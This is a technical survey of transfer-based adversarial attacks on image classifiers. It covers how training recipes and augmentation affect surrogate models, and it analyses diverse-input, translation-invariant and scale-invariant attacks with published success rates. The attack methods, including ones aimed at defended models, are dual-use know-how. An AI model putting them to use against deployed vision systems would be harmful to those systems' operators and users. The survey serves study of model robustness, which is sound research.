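The torchvision library offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights, and PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) documents both. For the older set, the developers trained for 90 epochs with random resized crops and horizontal flips. For the newer set they trained for 600 epochs and added:

- TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength to each image;
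- random erasing, which blanks out part of the image much as Cutout does, with a probability of 10%;
- label smoothing of 0.1;
- Mixup or CutMix, chosen at random with equal probability.

They also tried AutoAugment and RandAugment, but neither beat TrivialAugment.

DeiT and Swin are vision transformers, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. Their training recipes are nearly identical. Touvron and colleagues introduced the DeiT recipe in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020). Ze Liu and colleagues adopted most of it for *Swin Transformer* (2021), and Zhuang Liu and colleagues used a closely related recipe for ConvNeXt in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022). All three use RandAugment at magnitude 9, with a little random noise added to the magnitude.

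| Checkpoint | Added to crops and flips | Epochs | Label smoothing | Image mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older | nothing | 90 | none | none |
| ResNet-50, newer | TrivialAugment, random erasing | 600 | 0.1 | Mixup or CutMix |
| DeiT | RandAugment, random erasing | 300 | 0.1 | Mixup or CutMix |
| Swin | RandAugment, random erasing | 300 | 0.1 | Mixup or CutMix |
| ConvNeXt | RandAugment, random erasing | 300 | 0.1 | Mixup or CutMix |

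The last three rows describe models trained on ImageNet alone. Swin and ConvNeXt also come in versions pretrained on a much larger set of photographs, so those versions differ in training data as well.

The newer ResNet-50 weights raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.9%, and PyTorch reports the gain from each change. TrivialAugment and random erasing together account for 0.5 of the 4.7 points. Label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix account for 0.7, and the longer training for 1.8. The rest comes from changes such as a different learning rate schedule, less weight decay, averaging the weights during training, and shrinking the training crops from 224 to 176 pixels.

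The PyTorch developers warn that this breakdown is idealized. The 1.8 points for longer training are misleading, because training with the old recipe for 600 epochs would have gained much less. Longer training helps when the augmentation is strong enough to keep the images varied. So even for accuracy, which is easy to measure, they can't attribute a fixed share of the gain to augmentation.

An attacker can easily load the wrong weights. When PyTorch published the new recipe, the existing function call still fetched the older weights unless the user replaced the download address. The name "torchvision ResNet-50" alone could therefore refer to a surrogate with either set of weights. The surrogate's ImageNet validation accuracy, if the paper reports it, usually shows which set was used.

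### What the controlled experiment predicts for the newer weights

The newer ResNet-50 recipe uses two of the techniques that most reduced transfer in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Its label smoothing of 0.1 matches their mild setting, which on ImageNette cut untargeted attack success against DenseNet-121 by about two thirds. It also applies CutMix about half the time, which is in the middle of their 10% to 90% range.

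Mixup is gentler in the torchvision recipe. Zhang and colleagues drew the blending weight $b$ evenly between 0 and 1, whereas PyTorch's developers drew it from a Beta distribution,

$$b \sim \mathrm{Beta}(0.2,\, 0.2),$$

which puts most of its probability near 0 and 1. In about two thirds of draws, one of the two images gets more than 90% of the weight, so the result looks like an ordinary photograph with a faint ghost in it.

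On this evidence, the newer weights should make a worse surrogate than the older ones. How much worse is hard to predict, because Zhang and colleagues trained on ten classes and for far fewer epochs, and because one change in the newer recipe, weight averaging, may help transfer. Weight averaging tends to produce a network in a flatter region of the training loss, and sharpness-aware minimization, which directly optimizes for flatness, produced one of their best surrogates.

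### The same architecture with different weights

Nobody appears to have published the obvious test, which is to run the same attack on the same targets from both sets of ResNet-50 weights. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer weights for benchmarks, arguing that torchvision's updated ResNets use stronger augmentation and are more robust. That is a good reason to use them as targets, because an attack that only beats outdated models isn't very interesting, but it doesn't establish which set makes the better surrogate.

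The closest substitute is Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, who used transfer to measure how alike two networks are. For networks $A$ and $B$, let $X_{AB}$ be the images that both classify correctly, and let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be versions of an image $x$ crafted on $A$ and on $B$. Leaving out a small constant that prevents a logarithm of zero, their score is

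$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \ln\left[\frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \Big(\mathbb{I}[A(x_B) \ne y] + \mathbb{I}[B(x_A) \ne y]\Big)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The quantity in brackets is the transfer success rate in percent, averaged over both directions. If every image transfers both ways, the score is $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$.

Hwang and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared groups of ResNet-50s that differed in only one respect, and did the same with the small vision transformer ViT-S. They averaged the logarithms of success rates, so the percentages below are geometric means.

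| What differs within the group | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and weight decay | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Adversarial examples made on one ResNet-50 thus fool another from the same recipe about 69% of the time, and one from a different recipe about 26%. The average score across 69 different architectures was 2.73, or 15%. Most of the fall from 69% to 15% happens when only the training changes, although Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training.

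That comparison is slightly biased against architecture, because the two groups include different kinds of training. For the 69 architectures, Hwang and colleagues excluded models with unusual training, such as training on extra data, and kept only those with accuracies between 79% and 83%. The older torchvision ResNet-50, at 76.1%, would not have qualified. The 22 ResNet-50s trained by different methods include two that were trained on a billion unlabelled images.

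Augmentation accounts for only some of the variety among those 22. One is the standard PyTorch model, five use different augmentations (Cutout, CutMix, Mixup and two variants that mix internal features), and ten use the optimized recipes discussed below. Four come from the GluonCV library, and three of these have different first layers, so the architecture also varies slightly. The seven ViT-S models differ even more. They include models trained with the DeiT and original ViT recipes, and three that were pretrained without labels.

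A more serious limitation for an attacker is that the score averages both directions. Suppose images crafted on $A$ fool $B$ 45% of the time, while images crafted on $B$ fool $A$ only 7% of the time. The average is 26%, which doesn't show that $A$ is by far the better surrogate. Hwang and colleagues tried a one-way version of the score and found a correlation of 0.82 with the two-way version. Direction evidently makes some difference, but they don't report which training methods it favours.

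Their results show that the training recipe can change transfer a great deal when the architecture stays nearly the same. They do not show whether strong augmentation makes a ResNet-50 a worse surrogate overall or one that matches some targets better and others worse.

### Are vision transformers poor surrogates because of their training?

Vision transformers have a reputation as weak surrogates, and researchers disagree about why. Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, attribute the poor transfer to the attack. A conventional attack uses only the network's final prediction, although a transformer's earlier layers also hold information about the class. They instead attack predictions from several depths at once, which requires no change to how the developers trained the network.

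Zhang and colleagues suspect the training instead. Transformers are hard to train, so developers usually pretrain them on a large dataset and then fine-tune them with strong augmentation. If augmentation makes a surrogate's gradients less similar to those of its targets, this default recipe would make transformers worse surrogates whatever the attack.

They tested this on ImageNet with public checkpoints of ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, two transformers that divide an image into patches 16 or 32 pixels wide. By their account, the standard versions were pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tuned with Mixup and RandAugment. The alternative versions had no such pretraining and used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Both attacked convolutional targets, some of them adversarially trained, at a budget of 16/255. These are the untargeted success rates, averaged here over the six targets:

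| Surrogate | Accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | DI with momentum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.5 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 80.2 | 60.6 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 80.7 | 39.3 | 65.8 |
| ViT-B/32, SAM | 73.7 | 55.0 | 73.3 |

With PGD, adversarial examples from the SAM version transfer better to every target than those from the standard version, despite the SAM version's lower accuracy. For example, the transfer rate from ViT-B/16 to DenseNet-121 rises from 37.6% to 69.9%. Something about the standard training therefore clearly limits transfer.

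The experiment can't show that augmentation caused the gap, because the two versions also differ in pretraining data and optimizer. The optimizer alone might explain the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, SAM greatly improved transfer with no change in augmentation.

A cleaner test would be to train four copies of ViT-B/16 from scratch, one with SAM, one with strong augmentation, one with both, and one with neither. The last would probably have poor accuracy, since developers adopted strong augmentation for transformers to avoid this problem, but its transfer rate would still be informative.

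The same results also support Naseer and colleagues' side of the dispute. For the standard ViT-B/16, switching from PGD to diverse inputs with momentum gains 28 points, more than the 22 points from switching to the SAM checkpoint. Doing both gains 49 points, nearly the sum of the two. For ViT-B/32, the same two changes gain 27 and 16 points separately but only 34 together.

An attacker with a standard transformer can therefore recover much of the lost transfer by improving the attack, and a better-trained transformer helps further. Zhang and colleagues describe their explanation as complementary to the other one.

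### Why a ranking of surrogates doesn't isolate augmentation

Comparing how well the five checkpoints in the first table transfer can't isolate the effect of strong augmentation. The older ResNet-50 is the only one trained without a strong augmentation policy, but it is also the only one trained without label smoothing or image mixing, and it has the shortest training run. If it transferred best, any of these differences could be the reason. Adding more checkpoints with recipes copied from DeiT wouldn't help, because the same ingredients would still appear together.

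Architecture is a further complication. Hwang and colleagues described each of their 69 networks by 13 design features and fitted a model that predicts how similar two networks are from the features on which they differ. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layers and the size of the input image mattered about as much as basic components such as normalization and activation functions.

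A benchmark whose targets are mostly convolutional will tend to favour a convolutional surrogate. If DeiT ranks below the older ResNet-50 there, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from RandAugment and how much from DeiT's transformer architecture. Replacing some of the convolutional targets with transformers might reverse the order, even with the same surrogates.

Swin and ConvNeXt share most of their training recipe, so the difference between them mainly reflects architecture. Zhuang Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with a recipe close to ConvNeXt's, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Comparing this ResNet-50 with the older torchvision version would measure how the whole modern recipe affects transfer, but not the effect of augmentation alone.

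Even between the two torchvision checkpoints, which have the same architecture, PyTorch lists eleven changes to the training. Isolating the effect of TrivialAugment would require training a network with each change added in turn and measuring transfer as well as accuracy. PyTorch's developers already trained such a series to produce their accuracy figures, and training is the part of the experiment that takes the most compute.

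### Training length changes transfer by itself

Of the changes that come with strong augmentation, longer training is the most likely to cause confusion, because it can alter transfer even when the training images stay the same. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that surrogates from early in training transfer much better than fully trained ones, and links this to lower loss curvature.

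The ImageNet part of that study used ResNet-18, SENet-18, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-121. A full training run lasted 90 epochs, and most of the targets were torchvision's pretrained models. The fully trained surrogates were competent classifiers. The ResNet-18 surrogate, for instance, reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the target of the same architecture. A badly trained baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of stopping early, except perhaps for MobileNetV2, whose surrogate was almost six points less accurate than its target.

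Stopping early changes the learning rates used in training as well as the number of epochs. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 30 and 60, so a surrogate taken before epoch 30 has trained only at the highest rate. A high learning rate makes it harder for a network to settle into a narrow minimum, which could account for some of the effect. The same applies to comparisons of public checkpoints, because developers who lengthen training usually stretch or replace the learning rate schedule too.

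*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) applies a similar idea to ensembles. The attack uses several checkpoints from one training run, selected partly by their accuracy gaps, and the paper reports that it transfers better than conventional ensemble attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A surrogate trained on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, still gave an average success rate of 98.4%.

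The paper attributes the gain to the checkpoints being less overfitted than finished models. This agrees with the undertraining result. However, combining several checkpoints also smooths out the peculiarities of each, so the gain can't be credited entirely to stopping early.

Results from Hwang and colleagues may help explain why an early checkpoint works at all. On CIFAR-10, they compared a network trained for 180 epochs with networks at earlier stages. At epoch 20 the score was already 4.46, meaning that adversarial examples transferred about 86% of the time, averaged over both directions. At epoch 40 the figure was 96%. Most of what makes the finished network vulnerable apparently develops within the first quarter of training, so an attacker loses little by stopping early. However, they measured transfer only between the earlier networks and the finished one, not to other architectures.

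The undertraining studies show that training length matters within a fixed recipe, but not how epochs compare across recipes. They therefore don't establish that 600 epochs make the newer ResNet-50 a worse surrogate than 90 epochs made the older one. Strong augmentation slows overfitting, which is why developers can train for so long. A network that has seen 600 differently distorted versions of a photograph may be less overfitted than one that has seen 90 light crops of it.

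The ResNet-50 recipes for timm, a widely used library of image models, do not avoid this problem. *ResNet strikes back* (2021), by Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou, gives versions for 100, 300 and 600 epochs, but they also differ in their ingredients and settings because the authors tuned each for accuracy at its own training length.

Wightman and colleagues replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with binary cross-entropy. When Mixup or CutMix combines images of a beagle and a toaster, the network is trained to predict that both classes are present, instead of dividing its probability between them. A standard attack on such a checkpoint follows the gradient of the usual cross-entropy, which the network wasn't trained to minimize. A ranking of checkpoints can't show whether this mismatch helps or harms transfer.

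To separate the effect of augmentation from that of training length, an experimenter could train one architecture with light and with strong augmentation, save a checkpoint every few epochs, and plot transfer success over each run. Comparing the two runs at the same epoch would show the effect of augmentation at a fixed training length. An attacker would probably care more about how the runs compare at their peaks, since that shows which augmentation level can produce the better surrogate.

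### Cropping, colour and texture

So far "strong augmentation" has meant a combination of image changes, but there is reason to expect some of them to have opposite effects. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) studied how augmentation affects whether a network recognizes objects by shape or texture.

Researchers can test whether a network relies on shape or texture with images in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. A network that classifies this image as a cat rather than an elephant is relying on shape. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks usually rely on texture. Hermann and colleagues found that aggressive random cropping strengthens this tendency, while colour distortion, blur and noise weaken it. By combining milder crops with these distortions, they trained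 networks that classified most of the conflicting images by shape. Augmentation had a much larger effect than architecture or training objective.

The content of small crops helps explain the cropping result. A patch covering 8% of a photograph of an elephant may show only skin, and the network must still classify it as "elephant" from the skin alone. Colour distortion changes how the skin looks but not the outline, which makes the outline a more reliable cue.

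Augmentation could affect transfer by changing how similar the surrogate's gradients are to the target's. Two networks that rely on the same cues should be sensitive to similar pixel changes. Most public ImageNet models were trained with random resized crops, so a surrogate that also depends heavily on texture might match them well. Colour jitter would then reduce transfer by making the surrogate less like its targets, while heavy cropping might preserve or even improve it.

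However, a surrogate that depends less on fine texture may also be smoother, meaning that it reacts less abruptly to small pixel changes, and smoother surrogates tend to transfer better. Hermann and colleagues measured texture reliance but did not measure gradients, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

Nobody appears to have directly tested the link between these texture results and transfer. The public recipes are little help because DeiT, Swin, ConvNeXt and the newer ResNet-50 all keep the random resized crop and add a policy that includes colour operations, so they may both increase and decrease reliance on texture. A direct test would need only four ResNet-50s, one for each combination of mild or aggressive crops with or without colour distortion, all trained for the same number of epochs and without label smoothing or mixing. The experimenter would measure each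 model's reliance on texture and its transfer to a fixed set of targets. If transfer varied with the crops and colour distortion but not with the texture scores, the texture explanation would be wrong, but the experiment would still have measured the effect of each augmentation.

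## Diverse inputs and translation invariance: what averaging over transformed images does

An attacker who downloads a checkpoint can't change how its developers trained it, but can still transform the image before computing each gradient. Diverse inputs (DI) and the translation-invariant attack (TI) are two widely used ways to do this.

Diverse inputs and translation invariance both borrow from training augmentation. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) explain the analogy in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. In training, the developer adjusts the weights to fit a set of images. In a transfer attack, the attacker adjusts the image to fool a surrogate, so the image corresponds to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the targets to the test data. An image fitted to one surrogate overfits, much as a network does when it trains on too few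 photographs. Attacking several surrogates at once reduces this overfitting, but the attacker has to find or train them. Transforming the image has a similar effect and needs only one surrogate.

### Diverse inputs

DI changes only how the iterative attack computes its gradient. For images of 299 by 299 pixels, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* gives these steps:

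1. With probability $p$, transform the current adversarial image. Otherwise use it as it is.
2. To transform it, resize it to a random side length between 299 and 329 pixels.
3. Place the result at a random position on a black canvas of 330 by 330 pixels.
4. Run the canvas through the surrogate. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the untransformed image, working back through the padding and the resizing.
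5. Update the untransformed image with that gradient, with or without momentum.

The attacker submits the untransformed image. During the attack, an object grows by at most 10% and moves by at most 31 pixels, which is milder than a random resized crop.

DI draws one transformation per step, so any averaging happens across steps. With the paper's settings (a budget of 15/255, a step size of 1/255 and $p = 0.5$), the attack takes about 19 steps, and about half of its gradients come from transformed images.

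The experiment used 5,000 ImageNet validation images that every tested network classified correctly. These are some of the transfer success rates, in percent:

| Surrogate → target | Plain iterative attack | DI | Momentum | DI with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 → Inception v4 | 14.8 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 63.9 |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-152 | 8.9 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 47.9 |
| ResNet-152 → Inception v3 | 20.8 | 53.8 | 50.1 | 78.9 |

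DI alone helps about as much as momentum alone. In the first row, the two together gain 49 points, somewhat more than the sum of their separate gains (43).

DI barely weakens the attack on these single surrogates, which are still fooled more than 99% of the time. The drop is larger when the attack has to fool six networks at once. Without momentum, DI lowers the success rate on those six from 96.6% to 88.9%, while raising it on a seventh network, Inception v3, from 43.7% to 69.9%. A higher $p$ strengthens both effects. Resizing with padding transferred better than rotation or flipping.

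*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) uses a version of DI that shrinks the image, typically to no less than 90% of its side length, and pads it back to its original size. Relative to the canvas, this is nearly the same as enlarging a 299-pixel image and padding it to 330 pixels, because 299/330 is 0.906. But shrinking, unlike enlarging, discards some fine detail.

### The translation-invariant attack

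In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) set out to fool defended models, such as adversarially trained networks and classifiers that denoise or randomly resize their input. The models' attention maps suggested that they base predictions on different parts of the image than ordinary networks do. A perturbation fitted to the regions an ordinary surrogate relies on may therefore miss the regions a defended target relies on.

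To make the perturbation depend less on exact position, they fit it to many shifted copies of the image at once:

$$\max_{x^*} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L(T_{ij}x^*), \qquad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $L$ is the surrogate's loss with the correct label held fixed, and $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels along one axis and $j$ along the other, with $i$ and $j$ each between $-k$ and $k$. The weights $w_{ij}$ can be smaller for larger shifts.

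Computing this average exactly takes $(2k+1)^2$ gradients per step, or 225 for $k = 7$. Dong and colleagues approximate it by computing one gradient at the unshifted image and convolving it with a kernel made of the weights, so that each entry becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. The blurred gradient is then used in the usual sign step, with or without momentum.

The paper compares kernels using an Inception v3 surrogate with diverse inputs (DI). Against one adversarially trained Inception v3, the success rates were 32.6% for a uniform kernel, 45.2% for one that falls off linearly, and 46.9% for a Gaussian. Larger kernels helped up to about 15 by 15 pixels. The paper sets the Gaussian's standard deviation to $\sigma = k/\sqrt{3}$, where $k$ is the kernel's radius, and says this makes the radius $3\sigma$. The formula actually makes it $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$, so it is worth checking the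 code when reproducing the attack.

The main experiments used 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted as a success every perturbed image that the target misclassified. Adding TI to MI-FGSM raised the average success rate against eight defences from 14.5% to 29.5% when Inception v3 was the surrogate. When four ordinary surrogates were attacked together, adding TI to DI raised the average from 61.9% to 82.0%.

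### One surrogate counted as several

Lin and colleagues give a general account of why such transformations might work. They call a transformation $T$ loss-preserving if

$$L(Tx) \approx L(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Given such a $T$, they treat $f(Tx)$ as a new model derived from $f$ and call this "model augmentation". The attacker can then attack the derived models as an ensemble.

Their own transformation multiplies all pixel values by a constant. At each step, the attack averages the gradients from five copies of the image, with brightness scaled by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. To check whether scaling preserves the loss, they ran 1,000 ImageNet images through four networks at scales from 0.1 to 2.0. The average loss stayed nearly constant between 0.1 and 1.3. The darkest copy, at 1/16 (about 0.06), is below the range they tested.

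Lin and colleagues started with a variant of MI-FGSM that computes each gradient one step ahead of the current image. Adding the scaled copies raised the success rate of adversarial examples made using Inception v3 from 52.6% to 76.0% against Inception v4, from 51.4% to 73.3% against Inception-ResNet v2 and from 41.0% to 67.6% against ResNet-101.

However, an ensemble helps because its members disagree, and a transformation that preserved the loss exactly would produce a "new" model with the same loss as the old one. Any benefit must therefore come from small changes in the loss, which the definition allows by using $\approx$ rather than $=$.

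### When a transformation adds nothing

The chain rule makes this precise. An attack that averages over a random transformation $T$ follows the gradient

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_T[L(Tx)] = \mathbb{E}_T\!\left[J_T^\top\, \nabla L(Tx)\right].$$

The term $\nabla L(Tx)$ is the gradient at the transformed image. $J_T$ is the Jacobian of the transformation, a matrix that describes how each transformed pixel changes with each original pixel. Its transpose maps the gradient back to the original pixels. For a shift, the transpose moves the gradient back by the same distance. In *The Ultimate Combo*, Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024) used dozens of image operations in an attack of this form.

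Now suppose that $L(Tx') = L(x')$ for every image $x'$ in a neighbourhood of $x$. Differentiating both sides at $x$ gives

$$J_T^\top\, \nabla L(Tx) = \nabla L(x).$$

If the surrogate is exactly invariant to the transformation, every term in the average is the plain gradient, however many copies the attacker uses. In Lin and colleagues' attack, exact invariance to scaling would make all five copies produce the same gradient. The attack's large gains therefore suggest that the surrogate was not exactly invariant to scaling, even though its average loss hardly changed.

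$L(Tx)$ and $L(x)$ can be nearly equal and still have very different slopes. If they differ by a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.01 and a wavelength of 0.01, their values are never more than 0.01 apart, but their slopes can differ by up to $2\pi \approx 6.3$.

### A four-pixel example

Take an image of four pixels and a linear surrogate whose loss is $L(x) = w \cdot x$, with $w = (3, -1, 1, 1)$. The gradient is $w$ at every image. Let the transformation be a cyclic shift, which moves every pixel one place to the right and brings the last one round to the front. Carried back to the original pixels, the gradients for the four possible shifts are

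$$(3,-1,1,1),\quad (-1,1,1,3),\quad (1,1,3,-1),\quad (1,3,-1,1).$$

Their average is $(1,1,1,1)$. A plain sign step lowers the second pixel and raises the others, whereas the averaged step raises all four. If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$, the loss of a linear target rises by these amounts:

| Target's weights | Plain step | Averaged step |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1, 1, 1), the surrogate itself | 6ε | 4ε |
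| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2ε | 4ε |
| (1, 1, 3, −1) | 2ε | 4ε |
| (2, −2, 2, 2) | 8ε | 4ε |

Averaging weakens the attack on the surrogate, as DI did on the six-network ensemble. It doubles the attack's effect on the second target and on the third, which has a negative weight in a different position. But it halves the effect on the last target, which shares the surrogate's negative second weight. Averaging over transformations helps transfer if it removes something specific to the surrogate.

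The example also suggests why DI and momentum combine well. Without momentum, DI would take one sign step for each shift, and over four steps each pixel would go up three times and down once, so half of the movement would cancel. With momentum and $\mu = 1$, the running sum goes from $(3,-1,1,1)$ to $(2,0,2,4)$, $(3,1,5,3)$ and finally $(4,4,4,4)$. Three of the pixels rise at every step, and the second ends one step up.

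A surrogate that starts with weights $(1,1,1,1)$ has the same gradient under all four shifts. Transforming its input gains nothing.

### Training on every shift

Training can produce such a surrogate. Suppose a developer trains the linear model with a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, on a dataset that contains all four shifts of every image. Let $R(w)$ be the average training loss.

Shifting the weights has the same effect on the scores as shifting every image the other way. The dataset already contains every shifted image, so $R$ doesn't change. If $w^*$ minimizes $R$, its shifted versions therefore do too. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the four. By convexity,

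$$R(\bar w) \le \tfrac14\sum_{s=0}^{3} R(T^s w^*) = R(w^*),$$

so $\bar w$ is also a minimizer, and its four weights are equal. There may be other minimizers, but a small penalty on the squared size of the weights makes the solution unique, and training then has to arrive at equal weights.

Here training augmentation fully replaces the attack-time transformation, because shifting the image inside the attack no longer changes the gradient. However, the model can use only the total brightness of the image, since a linear model can ignore position only by giving every pixel the same weight.

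### Why deep networks leave something to average

The proof fails for a deep network because the training loss isn't convex in the weights. Two networks can both classify well while a network with their averaged weights classifies badly. Training may therefore produce a network that isn't invariant, even if the data contain every shift.

Training also lowers the loss at the training images and their augmented versions without directly controlling the gradients. When the network classifies an image correctly and confidently before and after a transformation, the loss is close to zero in both cases, even if the gradients differ. A flat loss curve like the one Lin and colleagues measured is therefore partly a sign of accurate classification.

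The attack also leaves the region that training influenced. After the first step, it computes gradients at images altered to raise the loss. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* was partly motivated by earlier findings that simple transformations can make adversarial images harmless. The network mislabels such an image until it is transformed, so the loss isn't invariant there, even if it is stable on clean photographs.

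No useful classifier can be exactly invariant to strong cropping. Suppose that cropping any image to either its left or right half did not change the loss $L$. Take any two images $a$ and $b$, and let $c$ combine the left half of $a$ with the right half of $b$. Then $L(a) = L(c)$ because their left halves match, and $L(c) = L(b)$ because their right halves match, so every image would have the same loss. A network trained on small crops can approximate this invariance only because both halves of a real photograph often show parts of the same object.

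The transformations used in training usually differ from those used in the attack. A random resized crop usually magnifies an object and leaves no border, whereas DI pads the image with black. A surrogate could be nearly invariant to the crops it trained on, yet its output could still change greatly when the image is padded.

### What TI's blur assumes

TI derives its blur from an assumption about gradients. The exact gradient of its objective shifts the image, computes the gradient there and shifts it back:

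$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{ij}^{-1}\, \nabla L(T_{ij}x).$$

Dong and colleagues then assume that shifting the image barely changes the gradient, $\nabla L(T_{ij}x) \approx \nabla L(x)$, citing the approximate shift invariance of convolutional networks. Under this assumption, the sum becomes an average of shifted copies of one gradient, which is the same as blurring that gradient.

But if shifting an image never changed the loss, the chain rule would give $\nabla L(T_{ij}x) = T_{ij}\nabla L(x)$, ignoring what happens at the image border, so the gradient would shift with the image. Shifting it back would recover $\nabla L(x)$, and with weights that sum to 1, the exact average would be the original gradient, without any blur.

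The four-pixel surrogate with weights $(3,-1,1,1)$ satisfies TI's assumption exactly because its gradient is the same at every image. A uniform kernel that covers the whole ring gives exactly the average $(1,1,1,1)$. Yet this model isn't shift-invariant. A model can satisfy the assumption and be shift-invariant only if shifting its gradient leaves the gradient unchanged, in which case blurring has no effect.

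To support the assumption, Dong and colleagues shifted 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels and found that the average loss of four networks varied smoothly and only a little. This test measured the loss, so it doesn't show that the gradient stays the same, and measurements by Jiang and Chen make that unlikely. They added random noise of at most 1/255 to each pixel value and compared the gradients before and after. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.81 for an Inception v3 and 0.64 for a ResNet-50. Shifting the whole image by several pixels probably turns the gradient further than such faint noise does.

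TI works against defended models, but this may be due more to the blur than to averaging over shifted images. Blurring the gradient produces smoother perturbations, which may be harder to remove with a denoiser, JPEG compression or resizing.

The results on ordinary targets fit this explanation. Dong and colleagues added TI with a smaller kernel, 7 by 7 pixels, to DI on four surrogates. The success rate didn't change on average across the twelve transfers to Inception, Inception-ResNet and ResNet v2 targets, but it rose in all eight transfers to VGG-16 and the older ResNet v1, by an average of 10.5 points. Those two networks usually take 224-pixel inputs, so the 299-pixel adversarial images probably had to shrink first, which removes fine detail. This is a guess about the set-up, and the two networks differ from the other targets in more than input size.

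Dong and colleagues don't report a comparison between the blur and the exact average over 225 shifted images, which would test the ensemble explanation directly. If the exact average transferred as well as the blur, that explanation would hold. If it transferred much worse, the smoothness of the perturbation would be the better explanation.

An attacker can't rely on augmented training to replace every attack-time transformation. If training made the surrogate exactly invariant to resizing and padding, DI would have no effect. But TI would still blur the gradient even if the surrogate were exactly invariant to shifts.

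### Do more invariant surrogates gain less?

The derivation implies DI should help less as a surrogate becomes more invariant to resizing and padding. Nobody appears to have tested this by training surrogates with different amounts of both and measuring the gain from DI on each. A useful measure of invariance would be the cosine between $J_T^\top \nabla L(Tx)$ and $\nabla L(x)$ at the images the attack passes through. An attacker could compute it before choosing an attack, because it requires only the surrogate.

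Indirect evidence suggests that DI still helps substantially when the surrogate was trained with ordinary augmentation. The Inception surrogates in the original DI experiment were very likely trained with random resized crops, yet DI raised the momentum attack's success rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 by 27 points. The standard ViT-B/16 in Zhang and colleagues' test, trained with RandAugment and Mixup, also gained a lot from DI with momentum. Neither experiment included the same network trained without augmentation, so DI's gain may have been larger in that case.

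Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, focus on the surrogate's early layers. They write the surrogate as $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ is the early layers and $g$ is the rest, so the output for a transformed copy $Tx$ of the image is $g(h(Tx))$. They argue that if $h$ responds to all the copies in nearly the same way, the gradients will be redundant. Their attack cuts the image into blocks, stretches some and shrinks others while keeping the overall size fixed, then applies a perspective tilt to the whole image.

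This is the invariance argument applied to part of the network, and it holds in only one direction. If $h(Tx) = h(x)$ throughout a neighbourhood, the losses match and the transformation adds nothing. But the gradients can be the same even when the early responses differ, because the later layers can remove the difference, so the relevant property is the invariance of the whole network. For example, if the early features move with the object and the last layers average over all positions, $h$ changes with every shift while the loss may not change at all.

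Liu and colleagues ran their attack on two surrogates, ResNet-18 and the much deeper ResNet-101, with 21 transformed copies of the image per step. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 transferred better to seven of the ten other target models. The researchers interpret this as a sign that transfer depends partly on whether the surrogate's early layers preserve the differences that transformations create.

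The comparison doesn't isolate that property, because it has no attack without transformations and ResNet-18 might be the better surrogate to begin with. The order also depends on the attack. Against a ResNet-50 target, three of the six transformation methods in the same experiment do better with ResNet-101 as the surrogate. Liu and colleagues measure early-layer responses, but they hold one convolutional network and one vision transformer fixed. Their measurements can help compare transformations but can't show how the gain changes from one surrogate to another.

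Jiang and Chen hold the attack fixed and vary the surrogate. On ImageNet, with a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, applying DI at every step raised the average success rate against four targets from about 44% to 59%. They attribute the gain to reduced noise. A standard network's gradient changes direction under tiny disturbances, and averaging over transformed images cancels some of that variation. When they averaged 20 transformed gradients at clean images, the signs agreed slightly better with the gradient signs of each of three targets, by 0.0053 on average. An improvement this small could explain the gain only if its effect built up over many pixels and steps.

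Their measure of gradient consistency separates standard surrogates from adversarially trained ones, but they acknowledge that the size of DI's effect doesn't rise or fall steadily with it. For four standard CIFAR-10 surrogates, the gains at $p = 0.5$ all lie between 2.1 and 3.9 points, and a trend is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

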